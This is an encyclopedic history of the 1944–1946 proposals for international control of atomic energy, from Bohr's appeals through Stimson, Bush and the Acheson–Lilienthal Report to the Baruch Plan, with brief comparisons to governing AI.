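# The Baruch Plan and the early proposals to control atomic energy as precedents for governing AI

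## The atomic bomb and the question of control in 1945

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the plan, every country would have left dangerous atomic work to the Authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system of control was running. The Soviet Union did not accept the plan, and the talks stalled. It tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

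Scientists and officials had been making proposals of this kind since 1944. They called the aim "international control", meaning binding international regulation of atomic weapons and of the materials, plants and research behind them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied these proposals for lessons on governing powerful new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Great powers had seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the only state that possessed it had considered giving up its monopoly, a combination that Zaidi and Dafoe thought rare. They also cautioned that this is a single case, and that states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private firms do most of the work on AI.

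### From uranium to a bomb

The nuclei of a few very heavy elements split when a neutron hits them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of them do, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain one, according to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Five consultants to the State Department wrote the report, which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the chairmen of the two groups behind it.

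Uranium as it comes out of the ground will not make a bomb. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter isotope that splits readily. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's public account of the bomb project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth in 1945, explains that a block of pure natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction, however large it is. In a reactor, then called a "pile", engineers get round this by spacing the uranium out in a lattice and adding a moderator such as graphite, which slows the neutrons so that uranium-238 captures fewer of them. This does not work for a weapon, because slow neutrons would give only a feeble explosion and a pile is usually far too big to carry.

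A bomb-maker therefore needs fissile material, meaning uranium-235 or plutonium in a form that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. (Documents from the 1940s call it "fissionable" material.) The work starts with mining and refining uranium ore. From there, a state can take either of two routes to fissile material.

One way to make material for a bomb is enrichment, which means separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by the tiny difference in their mass. The American plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity.

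The other route uses a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons during the chain reaction and turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so a chemical plant can extract it from the used uranium. The United States did this at Hanford, in Washington State.

Either way, the last step is to make the fissile material into a weapon, which was the job of the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. American scientists had followed both routes by the summer of 1945, using uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

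Barnard and colleagues identified three problems that a state must solve to build atomic weapons: supplying the raw material, producing enough fissile material of sufficient quality, and making weapons from it. They called an activity "dangerous" if it solved one of these problems, or would do so after subtle alterations to the plant. Uranium mining was dangerous by this definition, even though a mine alone is not enough to make a bomb.

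Barnard and colleagues also considered thorium as a raw material. Thorium cannot maintain a chain reaction by itself, but with a fair amount of uranium to start the process, a reactor can convert it into another atomic explosive. Controlling uranium would therefore be enough in principle, and rules on thorium would guard against some uranium escaping control. Barnard and colleagues knew that joining the lightest nuclei releases energy, as happens in the sun, but they did not expect anyone to maintain such reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. The hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in November 1952, drew on that source for a fraction of a second, but it still needed a fission bomb to set it off, and therefore uranium.

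### Why a simple ban looked costly

Most of the steps needed to make an atomic bomb are also needed to produce atomic power. President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, acknowledged in a joint declaration of 15 November 1945 that military use of atomic energy depended in large part on the "same methods and processes" as industrial use (Truman Library, 1945). Both begin with the same ore, and a reactor that burns natural uranium for heat inevitably produces plutonium as well. For much of the process, a peaceful programme differs from a military one only in what its owner intends to do next.

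Barnard and colleagues thought some reactors could run on material unsuited to bombs without producing more bomb material. But other plants would first have to make that fuel, and those plants could also make bomb material. They estimated that for every kilowatt from the safer reactors, about one kilowatt would have to come from the dangerous plants.

This left anyone who wanted to forbid the bomb with an awkward choice. A treaty could outlaw weapons but leave the mines, separation plants and reactors in national hands, with little more than each government's word to keep it from using them to make a bomb. The alternative was to outlaw the whole field. Barnard and colleagues reported that some people had responsibly suggested burying the idea and making further research illegal. They rejected the suggestion, partly because they did not believe that anyone could suppress the wish to know,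 and partly because of what the world would lose.

The peaceful benefits of atomic energy were still a matter of forecast. The consultants relied on a panel of four physicists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer, who had advised the War Department. The panel expected large demonstration power plants within a few years and did not think the supply or cost of fuel would be a serious limit. It saw no scientific basis for small atomic engines in cars or aircraft. It also thought that atomic energy would probably be worth more as a research tool than as a source of power, and that its greatest benefit might be in treating cancer. Nobody had yet built a commercial power station, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe the economic value of the technology in these years as unclear. But the people drafting proposals took its promise seriously, and nearly all of them looked for a scheme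 that would prevent atomic weapons while preserving the peaceful uses.

### One state with the bomb

The United States built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, a wartime programme that Britain joined as a junior partner and to which Canada contributed. When the war ended, all three governments had the essential knowledge, but only the United States had the plants and the bombs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it still had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and had more than 100 by 1949.

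Opinions differed on how long the monopoly would last. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, claimed in May 1945 that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years. The declaration of November 1945 supported Bush and Conant's view, stating that no single nation could in fact have a monopoly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

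Meanwhile the wartime alliance was breaking down. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Yalta conference of February 1945, where Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met to plan the end of the war, as a high point in relations. By March the allies were quarrelling over Poland and Romania, and Stalin suspected that the West would make a separate peace with Germany. In February 1946 a newspaper columnist revealed that a Soviet spy ring had operated in Canada, and the American diplomat George Kennan sent Washington his "Long Telegram", a bleak analysis of Soviet conduct. The Soviet Union then missed the deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and in March Churchill gave his speech about an "iron curtain" across Europe. The United States was drafting its plan for international control during those same weeks.

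### The Security Council and the veto

Fifty nations signed the Charter of the United Nations on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test. The Charter does not mention atomic weapons. It created a Security Council with the main responsibility for keeping the peace, so any atomic treaty with real penalties would need rules on how it related to the Council.

The Security Council created by the 1945 Charter had eleven members. Five were permanent (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States), and six were elected for two-year terms. Under the original wording of Article 27, procedural decisions needed any seven votes. All other decisions needed seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a vote against by one permanent member could defeat a decision that the other ten members supported. This power is known as the veto,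 although the article does not use the word.

The veto had an exception. A state that was party to a dispute had to abstain when the Council voted on settling the dispute peacefully, but not when the Council voted on sanctions or force. If inspectors had found a secret bomb factory in the Soviet Union or the United States, the Council could have taken up the case, but the accused government could have vetoed any punishment.

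The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. Its members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada, and none of them had a veto. In November 1946, for example, the Commission passed an American motion by ten votes to two. But it could only make recommendations, and these went to the Security Council, where the veto applied. The Soviet side had insisted that the Commission report to the Security Council at a meeting in Moscow in December 1945, according to *United Nations Atomic Energy Commission stalls out*, a short history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, the Oak Ridge weapons plant.

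### The people

Truman became President on 12 April 1945, the day Roosevelt died. James Byrnes, his Secretary of State from July 1945 until January 1947, handled the first atomic diplomacy with Moscow. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that Byrnes set up in January 1946 to study control. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and sold electricity, led the consultants who drafted the committee's report. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute most of the report to one of those consultants, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. Groves, an army engineer who deeply distrusted the Soviet Union, sat on Acheson's committee. Baruch, who had advised presidents since the First World War, was 75 when Truman made him the American representative on the Commission.

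Joseph Stalin led the Soviet government. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, negotiated with Byrnes in London and Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, gave the Soviet reply to Baruch.

### Timeline, 1944 to 1952

Zaidi and Dafoe supply most of these dates. The publication date of the American report comes from the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

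- 16 May 1944: The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urges Churchill to seek international control, without success.
- 26 August 1944: Bohr makes the same case to Roosevelt.
- 30 September 1944: Bush and Conant warn Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, of a coming arms race.
- 4–11 February 1945: Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin meet at Yalta.
- 12 April 1945: Roosevelt dies and Truman succeeds him.
- 26 June 1945: Fifty nations sign the United Nations Charter.
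- 16 July 1945: The United States tests the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 21 September 1945: Stimson puts a proposal for international control to Truman's cabinet.
- 15 November 1945: The United States, Britain and Canada call for a United Nations commission on atomic energy.
- 16–26 December 1945: Byrnes, Molotov and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, meet in Moscow and agree on the commission.
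- 24 January 1946: The General Assembly creates the Atomic Energy Commission.
- 18 March 1946: Truman appoints Baruch.
- 28 March 1946: The State Department publishes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.
- 14 June 1946: Baruch presents the American plan to the Commission.
- 19 June 1946: Gromyko presents the Soviet proposal.
- 1 and 25 July 1946: The United States tests two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.
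- 1 August 1946: Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which puts the American programme under a civilian agency.
- December 1946: Soviet scientists achieve their first chain reaction.
- 31 December 1946: The Commission's first report reaches the Security Council, after a vote of ten to none with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.
- 4 January 1947: Truman accepts Baruch's resignation.
- 10 March 1947: The Security Council asks the Commission for a second report.
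- 4 November 1948: The General Assembly records its deep concern at the deadlock.
- July 1949: The Commission ceases to be active.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 11 January 1952: The General Assembly dissolves the Commission.
- October 1952: Britain tests its first atomic bomb.
- November 1952: The United States tests a hydrogen bomb.

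## The first proposals, 1944 to January 1946

The first proposals for international control were a few pages each and mostly shared the same aim. They differed on when to approach the Soviet Union and how much the United States should give up before it could check what other countries were doing.

### Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British team on the Manhattan Project. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) wrote that the work had taken "a much smaller effort than might have been anticipated". The scientists also kept finding easier ways to produce the materials. If bombs became easier to make, other industrial countries would make them too. In a 1964 talk at Los Alamos, edited by Meade (2023) as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer said that Bohr also expected the alliance with the Soviet Union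 to break down once the war ended.

Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it. He feared that if Moscow learned of the weapon from its use, the wartime partners would lose all confidence in one another and could not negotiate about control afterwards (Aaserud, 2006, *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*). In a later memorandum, from March 1945, he added that an offer made after rival programmes were well advanced might look like "an attempt at coercion".

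Bohr wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944 and quoted its political passages in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He asked every country to give up secrecy by exchanging scientific information and being open about its industry, including its military preparations. Bohr thought such concessions "hardly conceivable" unless each country received a guarantee of common security in return. He also wanted every nation to be able to share in the industrial uses of atomic energy.

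Zaidi and Dafoe note that Bohr gave no specifics on how this would work, including the order of steps, verification, raw materials, and what would happen to existing plants and weapons. He added a little detail in March 1945, proposing that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, be open to international control. A standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, would recommend changes to the controls as the science advanced. He believed that the unusual effort needed to produce fissile material would make supervision easier, provided that inspectors had a guaranteed right to carry it out. In the passages he later published, he still did not say who would own the plants or what would happen to a state that cheated.

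Aaserud calls Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 a disaster. Churchill was preparing for the Normandy landings and spent much of the time discussing other things with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Roosevelt received Bohr warmly on 26 August and promised to raise his ideas with Churchill. The two leaders then met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and agreed on a note dated 19 September, which is reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.) They rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project with a view to an international agreement. They agreed that their governments would keep working together on atomic energy, for military and commercial purposes, after the defeat of Japan. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information,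 "particularly to the Russians".

Oppenheimer thought that Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood the proposal. Bohr wanted somebody with Roosevelt's authority to talk about the future with Stalin, or with somebody who had Stalin's authority, and he did not yet want to tell the world anything. Aaserud traces the suspicion of Bohr mainly to a letter from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa inviting him to Moscow, although Bohr had written his polite refusal with the help of the British secret service. Bohr had also discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt, who had no formal clearance. The secrecy protected less than the two leaders supposed, because the Soviet Union had known about the Manhattan Project since 1942, according to Atomic Archive.

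Nobody made an early approach to Moscow, so it is hard to say whether one would have worked. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said in 1964 that he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope" of success. But he also pointed out that Bohr hoped the offer itself would change Soviet policy by giving Moscow a reason to behave differently. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Bohr had more success with other scientists at Los Alamos, notably Oppenheimer.

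### Bush and Conant's memorandum, September 1944

The men who ran the American programme learned of these conversations late. Roosevelt called Vannevar Bush to the White House on 22 September without telling him the subject. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records the President saying that Frankfurter had come to him, very worried about how governments would handle the project after the war. Bush met General Groves the next morning, and neither man saw much danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret matters, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). But Bush was alarmed that Roosevelt had apparently negotiated with Churchill about the post-war years without consulting his own advisers. He told Stimson on 25 September that the President had thought the matter "only part way through", according to a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

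Five days later Bush and James Conant sent Stimson their own proposal. They started from the estimate that other countries could catch up within about four years, and they thought the United States could not keep a monopoly of the raw materials. They therefore expected secrecy to protect the American lead for only a few years, and they thought too much of it could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union.

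Bush and Conant proposed that the United States share its scientific information with all countries and keep back only the manufacturing and military details. An international organisation would oversee the exchange and carry out inspections, and its staff would have access to laboratories and military establishments in every country. This was more specific than Bohr's general call for openness. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the exchange of information and the inspections were the only concrete measures in the memorandum. It had no procedure for dealing with bombs that the United States had already built, or with a country that turned the inspectors away.

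### The months before Hiroshima

After Roosevelt died, the question passed to Truman, who had only just learned about the bomb and did not know of the Hyde Park note, according to the history of the Manhattan Project published by OSTI, the American energy department's information office. Stimson briefed him on 25 April. In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Stimson wrote that he expected the first bomb within four months. He wrote that no other country could reach the American position for some years, but that it was "practically certain" that the United States could not hold that position indefinitely.

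Truman's advisers drew different conclusions. Bush and Conant still wanted free exchange of information within an international organisation. Groves, who expected a long monopoly, thought the bomb would give the United States a lasting military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead with research as fast as possible, without partners.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made the next proposal. A committee of seven, under the physicist James Franck, completed the Franck Report on 11 June 1945. Historians remember it mostly for its advice that the United States should demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, before using it on Japan. The committee linked this advice to control, arguing that if the United States released such a weapon without warning, other countries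 would find it hard to trust an American promise to renounce it.

Franck's committee also went further than Bohr or Bush and Conant in describing how control might work. One option was to ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs in quantity, but this would also rule out large-scale atomic power. The other was to allow more mining but track what happened to each pound of uranium. Either way, countries would give up some of their sovereignty, and the committee insisted that signed agreements would not be enough without effective controls. It did not design the organisation that would do the rationing or the accounting.

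Bohr's idea of speaking first to Moscow was nearly adopted that summer. The War Department's panel of four physicists recommended that the United States talk to its allies about the future before it used the bomb. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, agreed. The obvious occasion was the Potsdam conference in July, where Truman was to meet Stalin and Churchill. But Byrnes opposed any such talk, Churchill did not want a serious one, and Stimson lost some of his enthusiasm after seeing the Red Army. Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter, to keep the occasion casual, and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon, but did not mention international control. According to Oppenheimer, in the talk that Meade edited, Truman made the remark partly so that nobody could later accuse the Americans of the worst kind of secrecy.

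### Stimson's memorandum and the cabinet

Stimson returned to the subject in a memorandum of 11 September 1945, now proposing a direct offer to the Soviet Union after discussion with Britain. He worried that the Americans would only deepen Soviet suspicion if they negotiated on other matters with the bomb on display.

The offer in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* had three parts. The United States would stop making and improving atomic bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed that none of them would use a bomb in war without the consent of the other two. Finally, the three governments might exchange the benefits of future peaceful work.

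Earlier proposals had dealt with information and inspection, but Stimson proposed impounding the existing American bombs. Only three governments would have had to agree, which made his plan simpler to negotiate than a United Nations scheme. The plan included no inspectors, so Britain and the Soviet Union would have had to trust that the American bombs stayed impounded, and the Americans would have had to trust that no Soviet laboratory was working on a bomb.

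The cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Much of the argument was about whether to give the Soviet Union "the secret" of the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed. The next day *The New York Times* reported that Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, had a plan to share bomb data with Moscow. Stimson's written terms were clear enough that a memorandum in the State Department's files summarises them correctly as halting manufacture, impounding bombs and exchanging peaceful benefits. But "sharing" could mean basic physics, the design of a power station or the design of a bomb, and cabinet members used the word in different senses. Truman decided to consult Britain and Canada before approaching the Soviet Union.

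### Bush's stages and the November declaration

On 3 November, only a week before Truman was due to meet Attlee and Mackenzie King in Washington, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy paper, according to OSTI. Bush answered with the most detailed scheme so far. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it was also the first to proceed in stages, ending with the United States giving up its atomic weapons. "Stages" became the usual word for the agreed order in which states would disclose information, admit inspectors, and give up plants and weapons.

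In Bush's first stage, a United Nations agency would spread scientific information, and every country would open its basic research laboratories to foreign scientists. The United States would give up little, and the exchange would test whether other countries meant to cooperate. If this stage went well, the United Nations would set up an inspection system in the second. Countries would gradually exchange information about raw materials and plants, leaving the most practical and secret know-how until last, and they would agree to use the information only for commercial purposes. In the last stage, all nations would use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the United States would convert its bombs to those purposes. Inspectors would watch for diversion, meaning the secret removal of material from a declared plant for use in weapons.

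The sequence gave the Americans an answer to the complaint that they would be handing over everything in return for promises. They would give up a little at a time and could stop if the other side did not do its part. The obvious drawback for Moscow was that the United States would keep its bombs until the very end. The two sides disagreed over the order of steps throughout the later negotiations.

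Just before the talks, Groves joined Bush in a second paper for Byrnes. It described a voluntary American step, meant to show that the country wanted no threat of sudden attack hanging over the world. They wrote that its only disadvantage was that the material would be unavailable for bombs "without a period of preparation". They called it one step of many, and thought its effect on the world might be good if the United States took it soon. The paper is surprising from Groves, given how much he expected from the monopoly, but the step was reversible and the United States would still have owned the material.

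Truman, Attlee and King issued their joint declaration on 15 November. They offered to exchange basic scientific information with any country that would do the same. They would not release detailed knowledge of industrial uses until there were enforceable safeguards, because so much of it also applied to weapons. Safeguards meant the accounting, inspection and monitoring that would show that nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The three leaders left a new United Nations commission to work out what the safeguards would consist of and who would run them. They accepted Bush's idea that the work should proceed in stages, and that each stage should build confidence before the next one began.

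So the Soviet Union first heard of the American approach from a public statement by three governments that had worked on the bomb together, which was roughly what Bohr had wanted to avoid.

### The Moscow conference, December 1945

Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to negotiate with, but it did not help him that autumn. Zaidi and Dafoe give this as his reason for turning to cooperation. He adopted a modified form of Bush's plan and took it to the foreign ministers' conference in Moscow in December.

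Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, led the committee that wrote the Moscow draft. Bush's plan had made each stage depend on the success of the one before. The committee kept his stages but allowed countries to begin a new one before they had completed the previous one.

If the exchange of technical information had been going well while the inspection system was still half built, Bush would have held back the more sensitive information until the inspectors were at work, whereas Cohen and Pasvolsky would have let the exchange continue. Their looser rule would have made it harder for one slow negotiation to block everything else, and it would have given the Soviet Union something of value sooner. But it would also have weakened the protection that had made the plan acceptable to cautious Americans. Senators who learned of the draft complained to Truman that Byrnes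 might give away information before any inspection existed.

At Moscow, the Soviet side hardly argued over the substance. Oppenheimer recalled that Byrnes had been rather afraid the Russians would ask him how to make a bomb, but that they were much less eager than Byrnes to discuss the subject. Stalin agreed to create a United Nations commission to study the control of atomic energy, which would report to the Security Council, as the Soviet side had insisted. He did not agree to inspection on Soviet territory, to any limit on the Soviet programme, or to a particular order of stages. He gave up very little, because his own programme, which had sped up after Hiroshima, could continue while the commission deliberated, as could the American one.

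### What the General Assembly asked the Commission to do

In the first resolution it ever passed, on 24 January 1946, the General Assembly gave the new Commission four tasks, which repeated almost word for word those that Truman, Attlee and King had listed in November. The Commission was to make specific proposals:

- for the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
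- for controlling atomic energy "to the extent necessary" to keep its use peaceful;
- for the elimination of atomic weapons, and of all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction, from national armaments;
- for effective safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that kept the agreement against those that broke or evaded it.

Bohr, Bush and Conant had already proposed exchanging information, and Bush and Conant had also asked for inspection. The third task covered the American bombs, which Stimson had proposed to impound and Bush to convert. The second task was the vaguest. Its wording could allow anything from yearly inspections of national plants to international ownership of every plant in the world.

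The Assembly also kept the requirement that the Commission work in separate stages. The resolution contained the strict rule, under which each stage had to be completed successfully and build the world's confidence before the next began, rather than the looser rule that Cohen and Pasvolsky had drafted. But it did not assign the four tasks to particular stages, so an American could conclude that safeguards had to be working before anyone gave up a bomb, while a Soviet reader could find nothing to prevent weapons from being eliminated first.

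## International ownership in place of inspection

The Commission had been formally created by late January 1946, but the United States still had no plan to bring to it. Byrnes had asked Acheson's committee to study what controls and safeguards would protect the country. The committee's other members were Vannevar Bush, James Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a lawyer who had been Assistant Secretary of War. They decided at their first meeting that nobody could judge safeguards apart from the plan they belonged to. On 23 January they appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, to draw up proposals.

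Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist of the five. Chester Barnard ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a vice president of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. The group worked on little else for seven weeks and toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Their guide at Los Alamos was the physicist Louis Slotin, who died in a radiation accident there three months later, according to the chapter nine notes to historian Gregg Herken's book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

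Barnard and colleagues had first expected to list several possible schemes, with the strengths and limits of each, and to recommend none. Instead, they unanimously agreed on one, which they offered as "a place to begin". Acheson's committee argued over two drafts with them, then endorsed the approach. Byrnes published the result as a basis for discussion, without adopting it as policy.

### The case against relying on inspectors

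The consultants started with the scheme that most people had in mind in 1945. Every country would keep its own atomic plants, promise not to make atomic bombs, and admit inspectors to check that it complied. The consultants tried to make this work but concluded that it offered "no prospect of security".

The consultants' main reason for rejecting a treaty that relied on inspection was political. Under such a treaty, every state could lawfully come close to building a bomb. A government that suspected a rival of cheating would have a strong motive to start secret work of its own, even if it had signed in good faith. Competition for uranium, which the consultants expected to be fiercer than the existing competition for oil, would make matters worse.

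The inspectors would also know less than the people they were inspecting. The operators of a national plant would have designed it and might have found a new process that inspectors would not know to look for. Barnard and colleagues concluded that the controlling body had to be at least as inventive and well informed as anyone trying to evade it. It could do this only by doing research and running plants itself.

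The consultants also thought inspection would be unpleasant for everyone. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors to guard against diversion. Inspectors would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, engineers and probably even students were working. Foreigners with legal immunities would ask questions in mines and factories and learn some industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Sooner or later someone would threaten or bribe an inspector, or a government would be accused of it.

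Recruiting good inspectors also looked difficult. Barnard and colleagues called inspection an "immense and dreary task" and compared the likely recruits to Prohibition agents. They thought good scientists would join an organisation that built things, but would not join or stay with one that only looked for bad faith.

These arguments vary in strength. The point about knowledge follows from how fast the technology was changing. The points about recruitment and friction were guesses, because nobody had run an inspectorate of this kind. The consultants also did not explain where the figure of 300 came from. Even so, they called inspection a vital part of any system and looked for other measures that would leave the inspectors with less to do.

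### Making the activity itself the violation

The proposal was to take the dangerous activities away from states altogether. Only the Atomic Development Authority could lawfully supply the raw material, produce fissile material in quantity, or work on atomic explosives. States and private firms could carry out the less dangerous activities.

If states may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to follow the ore through the refinery and the reactor to learn whether any of it goes into a bomb. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light". They applied the same rule to plutonium reactors built by anyone but the Authority, and they regarded interference with one of the Authority's plants as an even clearer warning.

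Under the rule, inspectors have to determine only whether a facility exists, not what a country intends to do with it, which they can rarely settle. The rule also gives earlier warning, because mining is the first step toward a bomb. The consultants wanted danger signals that were unambiguous and came soon enough for other countries to act.

International ownership could work in theory because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and uranium had so few commercial uses that a ban on private mining would cost industry little. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a lecture from an online course, adds that people in 1946 thought uranium was extremely scarce and therefore easy to control. But the consultants wrote that uranium was fairly abundant and that prospectors would find many new deposits. They thought the Authority could watch a limited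 area because rich ores occurred only under special geological conditions. The ban would be harder to enforce if states learned to use poor ores, so the consultants wanted the Authority itself to study how to use them.

AI lacks some of these advantages. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the nuclear supply chain appears easier to control without much disruption to industry, while AI is already used around the world. Anyone proposing joint ownership of AI development on this model would have to find an activity that few people have an innocent reason to pursue outside the joint body.

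The Authority would still have to find any mine or plant that a state had hidden. Barnard and colleagues thought the whole effort, from mine to bomb, was too large to conceal, although they had conceded in an earlier chapter that a state might hide even a vast programme. They suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it should take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let the inspectors in.

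### What the Authority would own, license and study

The consultants imagined something like a large public corporation. Lilienthal already ran one, and Barnard, Thomas and Winne came from big companies. The consultants left the new body's legal form open but expected a treaty to set out its powers. The body would recruit staff from many countries. Some part of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it, roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

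The plan of Barnard and colleagues divided the work as follows:

| Activity | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority only |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
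| Power reactors that use denatured fuel | States and firms, under licence and with frequent visits |
| Small reactors for research or for making radioactive materials | States and firms, under licence and with light inspection |
| Use of radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Anyone |

The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and do all the mining. It would sell by-products such as radium and vanadium through ordinary commercial channels. It would take over Oak Ridge and Hanford and build similar plants elsewhere. The reactors that made plutonium would also produce a lot of heat, so the Authority would become a large producer of power. It could hand over the electricity or steam at the plant and let each country decide how to distribute and use it.

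The Authority would still own fissile material while others used it. A country that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, obtain a licence and lease the fuel. The lease would give the Authority's staff a right to enter the building. For power reactors, the Authority could insist on permanent iron or lead parts where an operator might otherwise insert uranium or thorium to make new fissile material. Its engineers would visit often to give technical advice, and would see what was going on. Barnard and colleagues thought these visits would work far better than formal inspections.

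The consultants also wanted the Authority to do research on atomic explosives, so an organisation created to prevent atomic weapons would have been the only one allowed to study how to make them. They argued that the science was in its infancy and that ignorance of what might be possible was dangerous. If a new discovery made some other material usable in bombs, the Authority had to be the first to know. A ban on such research would be hard to enforce, and they did not want states to compete at it. But this would also have given the most sensitive knowledge in the world to an international staff whose home governments would have wanted it. The consultants put a lot of trust in these people, and Zaidi and Dafoe note how heavily the plan relied on the cooperation of internationalist scientists within the Authority.

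Barnard and colleagues did not want the Authority to control everything, because they thought a complete monopoly would be "hard to live under" and would bring back, to a lesser degree, the irritation and suspicion they expected from inspection. Many scientists and companies would therefore work in the field outside the Authority, which might also stop it from becoming too inward-looking. Countries could bid for the safer power stations, and those with little coal or water power would offer more. Barnard and colleagues left open how to finance the Authority, what to charge for power and how much to pay the owners of uranium deposits.

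### Spreading the plants among countries

Even if the Authority owned the plants, it could not stop a determined government from seizing the ones on its own territory. The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the host country's army, so they proposed to protect the plants by placing similar ones elsewhere.

As long as all the important plants were in the United States, other countries had to trust American good intentions or start secret programmes. Under the plan, the treaty would include a scheme for distributing the Authority's mines, refineries, reactors, separation plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. A government that seized the plants inside its borders would alert everyone and gain no immediate advantage, because its rivals would have comparable plants inside theirs.

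The Authority would hold as little bomb material as it economically could and, where practicable, store it in a form unsuitable for bombs. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to significantly affect a war. Other governments could use that year to prepare their defences or make their own bombs.

A year mattered so much because the scientists expected surprise attack to be decisive. Nuclear Policy 101 quotes a report by Zay Jeffries and other Manhattan Project scientists, who compared a world with atomic bombs to two men with machine guns in a room 100 feet square. With bare fists the attacker would have only a slight advantage, but with machine guns he was "sure to be victorious". The lecture rejects this reasoning, arguing that an attacker gains much less if the victim can still strike back, and concludes that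 the plan was stricter than the danger required. This objection assumes that countries have protected forces that could survive a first attack. No country had such atomic forces in 1946, and the consultants had no good reason to count on them.

A more awkward problem was that the geographic balance would have put plants capable of making bomb material in countries that had none. While the plan held, the Authority would run these plants, and everyone could see if a government interfered with them. If the plan collapsed, several countries would begin an arms race with plants they would otherwise have needed years to build. The consultants accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway, and they preferred an arms race that began openly to one that began in secret.

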